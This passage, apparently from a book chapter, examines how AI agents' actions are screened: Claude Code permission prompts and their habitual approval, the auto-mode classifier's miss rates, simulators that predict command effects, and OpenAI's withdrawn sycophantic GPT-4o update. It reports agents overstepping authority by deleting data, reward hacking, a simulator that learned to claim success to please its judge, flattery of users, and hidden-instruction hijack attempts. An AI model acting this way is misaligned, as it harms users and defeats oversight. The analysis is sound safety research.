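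The usual measurements of training progress had not revealed the problem. The firewall's alerts worked as a proxy signal because this misbehaviour produced unusual network traffic. An agent that deleted the wrong file would not have triggered them.

### Prompts that people approve by habit

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

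The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. The comparison with plans is also weak evidence, because a developer may reject a harmless plan to get a better one. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either switched off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

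Independent survey evidence also suggests that users pay uneven attention to permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Only 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so practitioners may save their attention for the prompts that seem to matter.

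Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The share was 70% among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

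*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records from public software projects rather than people's own accounts of what they do. The records covered 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but they think the drop in comments points to habit.

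### A classifier that answers the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides on actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them.

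The classifier is a language model working from written instructions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the results because they may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. (A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.)

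If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, this protection prevents the classifier from determining whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

More than twenty rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using untrusted code, using passwords the agent happened to find, and interfering with other people's work. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

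The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the effect on real actions from its employees' sessions and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless real actions blocked (10,000 actions) | Dangerous real actions missed (52 actions) | Artificial leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
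|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about one in nine of the dangerous actions the first stage caught.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If no person is available, it stops. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so the rule should rarely interrupt an agent that behaves well.

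Sending blocks to the agent first also spares people many false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the classifier's blocks would be justified, and a person who reviewed every block would soon learn to expect false alarms.

But continuing after a block gives the agent more chances to do harm. If the agent tried three equally dangerous actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

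### Why there were only 52 real cases

The classifier missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions, a false-negative rate of 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier would have to catch 300 dangerous actions without a miss to show, by the rule of three, that the rate was below 1%.

Real examples of dangerous actions are scarce because an agent has to attempt one in a real session, and then someone has to notice and label it. Anthropic took its examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. In the Atari games, a shortage of catastrophic moves would have made a classifier hard to train. Auto mode's classifier can work from written rules without examples, so the shortage mainly makes it hard to test.

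The sample may also be unrepresentative because it omits dangerous actions that nobody recognised, which are probably harder for a classifier to detect too. The true false-negative rate could therefore be higher than 17%, and the statistical range does not account for this possible bias.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

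### A dangerous command among harmless ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger test that avoided the shortage of dangerous commands by showing testers fake ones. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

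The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Fatigue could explain this decline, but not why the testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may not have understood the commands, or they may not have cared much because the environment was built for the study and a mistake could not destroy their own work. A developer who maintains a company's database has more reason to read the prompt and knows more about what a command might destroy.

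Keeping a person as a second check would have added almost nothing here. The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of these commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The study measured only how often each screen stopped a dangerous command, so a screen that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The evidence that auto mode seldom blocks harmless actions comes from the March test, which used different actions and an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic also designed this study of its own product. The study used plainly dangerous commands, which are easier for a classifier to judge than the questions of consent that had caused most of its earlier misses.

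People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

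Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A programmer, by contrast, may see hundreds of technical commands before a dangerous one appears. The two results suggest that people did poorly in Anthropic's study partly because of the kind of prompt and how often it appeared.

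Yan also tested a version in which a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The model referred all seven unauthorised actions, but participants then approved 46% of them. Auto mode has the same weakness when it hands control back to a person, who may still approve a dangerous action.

A third group set standing rules before the assistant started, choosing whether to allow, forbid or be asked about spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases and later approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unauthorised actions.

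### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how clearly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

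This comparison covers developers' real work, unlike the study with paid testers. But the sessions were not a random sample, and users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the task was. The results also depend on what led the safety systems to flag a session. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which involved serious harm. If the systems flagged those ten and 149 others in manual mode, 6.3% of the flagged sessions would involve serious harm. If they flagged the ten and 407 others in auto mode, the share would be 2.4%, although auto mode was no safer. The model that graded severity could also have made mistakes, particularly about what users meant to authorise.

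Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created artificial attacks and suggested improvements. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had not been shown.

In the other test, by the company Trajectory Labs, 0.09% of attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks, and none of 720 attempts succeeded when the same models ran in auto mode. The models themselves provided nearly all the protection, so the test is little evidence of what the classifier added.

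On this evidence, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended this default to every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March, it had said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. None of these studies measured how many dangerous commands such a person would stop on a system they know well.

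### Harder cases for the classifier

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In each, the user's aim was clear, but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far (95% range 74% to 87%).

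Part of the reason was that 37% of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. But even among the 160 actions it did check, it blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

Ji and colleagues consider their result compatible with Anthropic's 17% false-negative rate, because they tested only cases where it is hard to say what the user authorised. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. The test still shows that a single false-negative rate reveals little, since a developer who gives precise instructions and one who gives vague ones could get very different protection from the same classifier.

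### What the command does not show

The text of a command does not always show the harm it can do. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete files that the computer can rebuild, but a separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes two projects in which the agent proposes the same command, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in the other. A person or classifier that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

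To measure this problem, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run would also destroy a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. They also built a system called Caper, which runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. A language model then compares those changes with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

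| Screen | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver, without the record of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's approver, with the record of effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a record of what the command had actually done, the approver could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. It became selective only when it had the record of actual effects.

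The auto mode result reflects its design more than Anthropic's product, because both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models. Wu, Chen and colleagues also chose tasks that put any screen without this record at a disadvantage. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, where harm occurred in 19.7% with no screen, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

A record of effects still leaves out facts from outside the workspace. It can show that a folder has disappeared, but not whether a colleague needed it or whether another copy exists. It also doesn't show what the user meant by a vague request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when it lacks information about its environment. If the agent writes a faulty program, the record shows only a new file,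 because the harm comes when someone uses the program.

Caper can undo changes only inside its isolated copy. It can't take back a message or password sent to another service. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore cut off the copy's network access and recorded attempted connections, so that the approver could judge them before any data left. But a command that needs a real reply from an outside service can't finish without network access, and letting it connect means accepting effects that Caper can't reverse.

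## A learned simulator that people can judge

Caper tries a coding agent's commands in a copy of the workspace, but nobody can copy a kitchen or a busy road that way. With enough recordings of such a place, a learned simulator can replace the copy, and people can judge the predicted result of an action before anyone takes it.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested it with real people in a three-dimensional world. The 2022 simulator had only 50 million parameters, while one of the simulators that coding agents use in 2026 has 397 billion. But the newer systems have the same weaknesses, which are easier to see in the older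 ones.

### Rating behaviour that never happened

The 2022 version of ReQueST works as follows.

1. People explore the real environment while avoiding harm, and the computer records what they see and do.
2. The recordings train a simulator to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions.
3. The simulator produces clips of imagined behaviour, and people rate them.
4. The ratings train a second network, called the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any scene.
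5. The program searches for imagined behaviour that the reward model may be rating wrongly. People rate those clips too, and the reward model learns from the corrections. This continues until the people are satisfied.
6. The agent then acts in the real environment. It imagines many possible plans, picks the one with the best predicted ratings, carries out the first part and plans again.

Step 5 is necessary because random clips may not reveal the reward model's mistakes. In the original version, the program searched for four kinds of run. Runs with very high predicted ratings could expose loopholes, and runs with very low ones could show whether the reward model identified danger correctly. The program also searched for runs that several copies of the reward model rated differently, and for runs unlike any that people had already rated.

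For each kind, it chose the imagined run τ that maximized

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the run fits the kind of behaviour sought, p is the probability that the simulator gives the run, and λ sets how realistic the run has to be. If λ is too low, the clip may make no sense to a person. If it is too high, the search stays close to familiar behaviour and may miss the danger.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a square map with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. The agent started beside the goal in training, so it rarely came near the trap, but it started beside the trap in the test. Agents trained only on ratings of real runs never learned about the trap, and 75% of their test runs failed. With ReQueST, people rated imagined positions near the trap. The system learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

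The rater in this test was a program that had been given the trap's location, and the search succeeded only because λ was zero, which allowed unrealistic runs. A real person might have struggled to interpret them. In a car-racing game, where the agent saw images, the method worked best when it used only runs that were possible according to the simulator.

The search also avoids the Atari experiment's shortage of dangerous examples, because ReQueST can produce them whenever the reward model needs them.

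The 2019 simulator learned from random exploration, which can itself cause harm. Reddy and colleagues pointed out that the simulator could instead learn from recordings of experts acting safely, and that one simulator could be used for many later tasks.

### Apples near a cliff edge

Rahtz and colleagues had people do the recording and rating. Their "real" environment was a computer game in which the agent saw a small colour image from its own position and had 15 seconds to eat three apples. Two were in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge was a violation.

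Twenty contractors recorded 15,000 runs in 160 person-hours. They were told to explore widely instead of just collecting apples, because the simulator had to learn what every part of the arena looked like. Rating 700 short clips of imagined behaviour took another 10 person-hours. The first 500 clips showed the results of random actions, and the other 200 came from searches for clips with especially high or low predicted ratings.

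For each clip, raters drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom of the scale as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. When raters could only label moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, so these labels gave the reward model very few examples of success.

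In the arena, the agent imagined 128 sequences of 100 actions, chose the best, carried out its first 50 actions and then planned again. The computation took about 15 minutes for each 15-second episode, even when spread over 50 machines.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times first. ReQueST's agent ate two on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer violations in training. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its test episodes. The ordinary agent lost one point per fall. Rahtz and colleagues also tried penalties of five and ten points, but the agent failed to learn the task with either.

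All of ReQueST's violations during training were falls by the contractors while they were recording. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent these falls, and they expect that more careful recorders could bring the number close to zero.

That count omits the risk from tuning the reward model. Rahtz and colleagues chose some of its settings by testing the resulting agents in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task. They had no good alternative, because a reward model's accuracy on ratings outside its training data poorly predicted the agent's performance.

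In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching either block was a violation. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward permanently high and hardly collected any apples. ReQueST's agent took its rewards from the model of people's ratings, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. It was the only agent that could do the task, although it often touched the blocks in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

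The agent still found a loophole outside the reward model. The ratings measured only how close the agent was to an apple, so an agent that followed them would have stood beside one without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that gave a bonus when the predicted rating rose and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an eaten apple disappeared. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for mistakes hadn't caught this because it tested only the reward model, without the bonus rule.

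### Why a simulator without accidents can still warn

Rahtz and colleagues repeated the training without any recording that contained a violation. They trained a new simulator on the remaining recordings and collected new ratings of its clips. In tests, the resulting agent was about as safe as the original.

The new simulator had no examples of falls, but it had recordings of people near the edge, so it could produce clips of the edge getting closer. Raters knew what would happen next. The reward model learned to give low scores to views from near the edge, which gave the agent an incentive to turn back before it fell.

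This works only if there are visible states between safety and harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot opens its grip, and almost immediately after that it is too late to save it. Recordings of dropped plastic cups might help, if the simulator can apply them to porcelain. The robot might also stay safe by staying close to recordings of successful carrying. But that would not have been enough with the red blocks, because they stood between the agent and the apples and the agent had to learn to avoid them.

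The raters must also recognize the danger, because their ratings are only a substitute for the harm signal. Rahtz and colleagues expect that future AI systems may find ways to tamper with their rewards that people can't detect. A simulator may also lack the mechanism that causes the harm, as the monkeys used to test TGN1412 did.

The agent in the arena looked ahead 100 actions, or less than two seconds. If a plan led to a fall after that, the agent had no warning unless the reward model gave a low score to something within those 100 actions. The method also discounted later rewards by 1% per step, so a penalty at the 100th step counted 37% as much as one at the first.

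Finally, someone has to make the recordings safely. Twenty people can walk around a virtual arena at once, but few people can fly a helicopter. Rahtz and colleagues add that ordinary exploratory flights would not teach a simulator how a helicopter behaves during aerobatics. Experts would have to record those manoeuvres.

### How small errors grow

Looking further ahead would give earlier warnings if the simulator stayed accurate. But in the arena simulator, apples sometimes faded in and out of view, and long predictions could become a jumble of colours. So Rahtz and colleagues couldn't check the finished agent by running whole episodes in the simulator.

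A simulator's errors can grow quickly even when its prediction for each step is almost right. Suppose a robot walks parallel to a cliff edge 50 centimetres away, covering 10 centimetres per step. The simulator predicts that the robot will go straight, but the real robot turns a further tenth of a degree towards the edge with every step.

| Steps | Error in direction | Error in distance from the edge |
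|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1° | 1 cm |
| 50 | 5° | 22 cm |
| 76 | 7.6° | 51 cm |
| 100 | 10° | 88 cm |

The robot goes over the edge at step 76, while the simulated robot is still 50 centimetres from it. The position error after 100 steps is about 90 times the error after 10, because the error in direction keeps growing and each step takes the robot further off course. If the robot checks its real position after 50 steps and plans again, as the agent in the arena did, it can correct a 22-centimetre error in time. But checking doesn't help if the robot can't undo one of those first 50 steps.

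When a planner compares 128 imagined plans, it may also choose one that scores highest because the simulator wrongly predicts a good result. The robot algorithm SOOPER guards against this by penalising uncertainty, but the planner in the arena had no such safeguard.

More recordings improved the simulator, but the gains levelled off at around 100,000 runs. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that the network's design was then the main limit.

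### Language models that predict a command's result

For an agent that works on a computer, a simulator can predict text instead of images, such as what the terminal would print after a command or what the next web page would contain. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research, which has grown rapidly since 2025, and reports that models trained on recordings from structured text games can predict the next state with about 99% accuracy. If errors were independent, such a model would have only about a 61% chance of predicting 50 steps in a row without an error. Predictions also become less reliable in situations unlike those in the training data.

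Real software is harder to predict. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions, including terminal sessions, web searches and phone apps. A language model compared each prediction with the real result and scored it on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps. The larger simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, the highest of any model tested, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 57.7 on terminal commands and 37.8 on web searches. Scores were lowest for factual accuracy.

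Those figures date from June 2026. By October, a system called Trace2Env had scored 65.4 on the same terminal test (Long, Chen and colleagues, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, 2026). The system gives a newer language model a reference book compiled from recordings and keeps a running record of what the agent has changed.

An average score is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one command in 100 were destructive and a simulator with an average of 58.7 scored zero on every destructive command, its average would fall by only about 0.6 points. Predicting the immediate output can also be too easy a test for irreversible actions. Long and colleagues point out that deleting a file may print nothing useful. A simulator can predict that output perfectly and still fail to record that the file is gone, which matters only when the agent needs the file later.

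Long and colleagues tested this kind of consistency in a text game about household tasks. An agent solved 93% of the tasks in the real game and 97% in a simulation run by a language model with ordinary instructions. But when they replayed the actions from the simulation in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. In one case, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with a command that the game doesn't support. The simulator reported success, and the rest of the simulation was consistent with that false result. With Trace2Env as the simulator, the agent solved 88% of the tasks in simulation, and 85% succeeded on replay. In a science game, the success rate on replay was 60% with Trace2Env and 45% with the ordinary simulator.

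A simulator used to screen plans is dangerous if it reports success too readily, because it makes harmful plans look safe. Training can encourage this fault. The Qwen Team found that its simulator learned to add phrases saying that operations had completed successfully, because these raised its score with the language model that judged it. The team countered this partly by having a program check some answers against exact results. According to *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of stand-ins for real environments, using a stand-in that is confidently wrong can be worse than having none.

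One advantage of language simulators for studying rare events is that users can request those events. For example, a user can tell Qwen-AgentWorld to simulate a full disk or a service that keeps failing, so that an agent can practice on these problems often. Agents trained in such simulations got better at their tasks, and in one comparison they did better than agents trained with a live search engine. But users can only request faults they have thought of.

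### Warnings about failure and warnings about harm

In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interrupt an agent only when the model predicts trouble. Another language model created the training data by comparing failed and successful runs of the same task, finding where the failed runs had gone wrong, and writing warnings for those steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the first model further by rewarding it when the agent completed its task.

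With these warnings, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 78.9% of tasks in a science game, up from 54.6%, and 80.4% of web tasks, up from 72.7%. But a "pitfall" here means that the task fails or stalls. An agent that completes its task by deleting something another person needs is counted as successful. The results are therefore evidence of better task performance, but they don't show whether the agent did less harm.

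Two of the findings still matter for safety. The first is that forecasting further ahead didn't always help. In an earlier comparison on the web tasks, an agent solved 72.7% of them without forecasts, 74.1% with forecasts that stopped at the next subgoal, and 71.1% with forecasts of the whole remaining task. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors in the long forecasts may have disrupted agents that were already on the right track.

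Second, a model trained mostly on harmless steps rarely gives warnings. With the original training data, the model interrupted at only 3.2% of steps in the science game. When Wang and colleagues removed harmless examples until harmless and harmful ones were equally common, it interrupted at 26.4% of steps and the agent solved more tasks. This problem would be worse for a model meant to predict irreversible harm, which is usually much rarer than an ordinary mistake.

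*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses delayed harm. In one of its examples, an agent gets a project to run by changing the version of Python that the operating system depends on. This breaks other services, and the user may have to reinstall the system. In another, an agent tidies up by deleting logs that auditors will need later.

SafePred asks a language model to describe an action's immediate effect and its likely longer-term consequences, then checks these against written safety rules. If every proposed action looks too risky, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. SafePred doesn't simulate each future step, because errors would accumulate.

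Chen, Liao and colleagues report that SafePred achieved safety scores above 97.6% on two sets of tests, and up to 21.4% better task performance than screens that consider only the present situation. However, one set consisted entirely of attacks with hidden instructions, which the researchers classed as immediate risks, so a high score on it is little evidence that SafePred can predict delayed harm.

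### Whether screening with predictions reduces harm

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could use predictions as advice, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate based on predictions. The study tested four language models on office-type computer work and simulated household tasks. The first three columns of results score how well the agents followed safety rules in the computer work, from 0 to 100. The last three show the share of household tasks that the agents completed with confirmed safety.

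| Model | Computer work, no predictions | Advice | Gate | Household tasks, no predictions | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

The gate improved safety for all four models in the computer work, so predictive screening can do more than raise task scores. But three of the four completed less of their work with it, and in the household tasks only Gemini clearly benefited. With the gate, the models also had to process about 6.3 times as much text in the computer work and about 3.2 times as much in the household tasks.

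Advice was less reliable. In the computer work, agents changed their action in 88% to 95% of their responses to a prediction, but safety improved in at most 20% of the cases that Zhao and colleagues counted. An agent can easily replace one risky action with another.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, on recorded runs, asking models to judge the risk of actions up to six steps ahead. Models with good overall accuracy could still miss many risky actions. For example, if 5% of actions are risky, a model that never warns is 95% accurate but has a false-negative rate of 100%. Predictions also tended to get worse further ahead, where an early warning would be most useful.

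When Zhao and colleagues corrupted the content of the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent stop and reconsider, whatever the prediction contains. An interruption that needs much less compute might provide the same part of the benefit.

Zhao and colleagues also gave some agents correct predictions, which they had verified by trying the action in an isolated environment, but those agents still broke safety rules later in the task.

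## A chatbot update judged by users' immediate approval

Users can rate a chatbot's answer within seconds, but the effects of following its advice may take weeks to appear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly because early users had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

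OpenAI published two post-mortems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a short explanation and lists fixes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, gives a timeline and describes the checks that the model had passed.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the problem quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

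OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people. Restoring the old model couldn't help anyone who had already acted on the new one's advice, and ratings and usage data would reveal few of the outcomes still to come from that advice.

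### How approval entered the training

When OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Thumbs-down data can be useful because a user who presses that button has usually found something wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Those other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

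Changes that look harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose the training score is a weighted average of a main signal and a thumbs-up signal. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 for thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If thumbs-up has a weight of 10%, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If one change adds 10 percentage points to that weight, the candid answer still wins, by 7.2 to 6.6. If a second change adds another 10 points, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8, and training begins to favour flattery.

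OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up signal is therefore a likely contributor, but the size of its effect is unknown.

### What the testers noticed

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts spend time talking to the model, checked it for safety and tried it on a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good. In the user trial, an A/B test comparing two versions, users seemed to like the new model.

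Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. The safety checks that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, but this model could harm users who had no bad intentions.

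OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and a vague warning from people. It released the model because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, but training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. If the model had learned to win approval by flattery, the higher approval in the test would have looked like success. The experts were a more independent check because they compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI wanted from it.

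A small trial can also miss rare harm. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. A week-long trial with 50,000 users has about a 61% chance of including no such case, but a release to 500 million users would seriously harm about 5,000 people a week. Even if the trial did include a case, the approval data might not show it, because the person harmed might have liked the answers.

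### New checks and slower harms

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality. It committed to blocking a release based on proxy measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release.

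OpenAI's commitment to act on testers' judgements addresses the decision that went wrong in April. It will also cause false alarms, since an expert may dislike a harmless change in style. OpenAI did not specify how strong a tester's objection must be to stop a release.

In its first post-mortem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users later regret. But long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, and someone who depends on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it. OpenAI also promised users more control over the model's personality. This could help people who dislike flattery, but it also lets others ask for more.

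Emotional reliance is harder to test for than sycophancy. A tester can show a model a bad business plan and see whether it praises the plan. Reliance develops over many conversations, and each answer may look kind and reasonable by itself. In May 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its release checks. The second post-mortem appeared eight days after the rollout began, too early to measure any effect that takes months, and it contains no results from the new tests.

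Press reports provide some evidence of slower harm. A New York Times article described people who spiralled after asking a chatbot questions, and it prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. Such cases show what can happen to a user, but not how often it happens or how much a particular update contributes. Measuring that would require following similar people who used different versions of the model.

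### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, because a trial that waits for deaths can take years. They often measure something earlier, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, and call it a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for using one. Once we know how the proxy has changed in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the risk of the late outcome. In symbols,

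λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S(t) is the history of the proxy up to then, and x is the treatment. The proxy must also carry some information about the outcome, or it would satisfy the equation uselessly whenever the treatment had no effect.

The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome other than through the proxy. For example, a cancer drug may shrink tumours but also poison the heart. Two patients with equally small tumours would face different risks depending on whether they had taken the drug.

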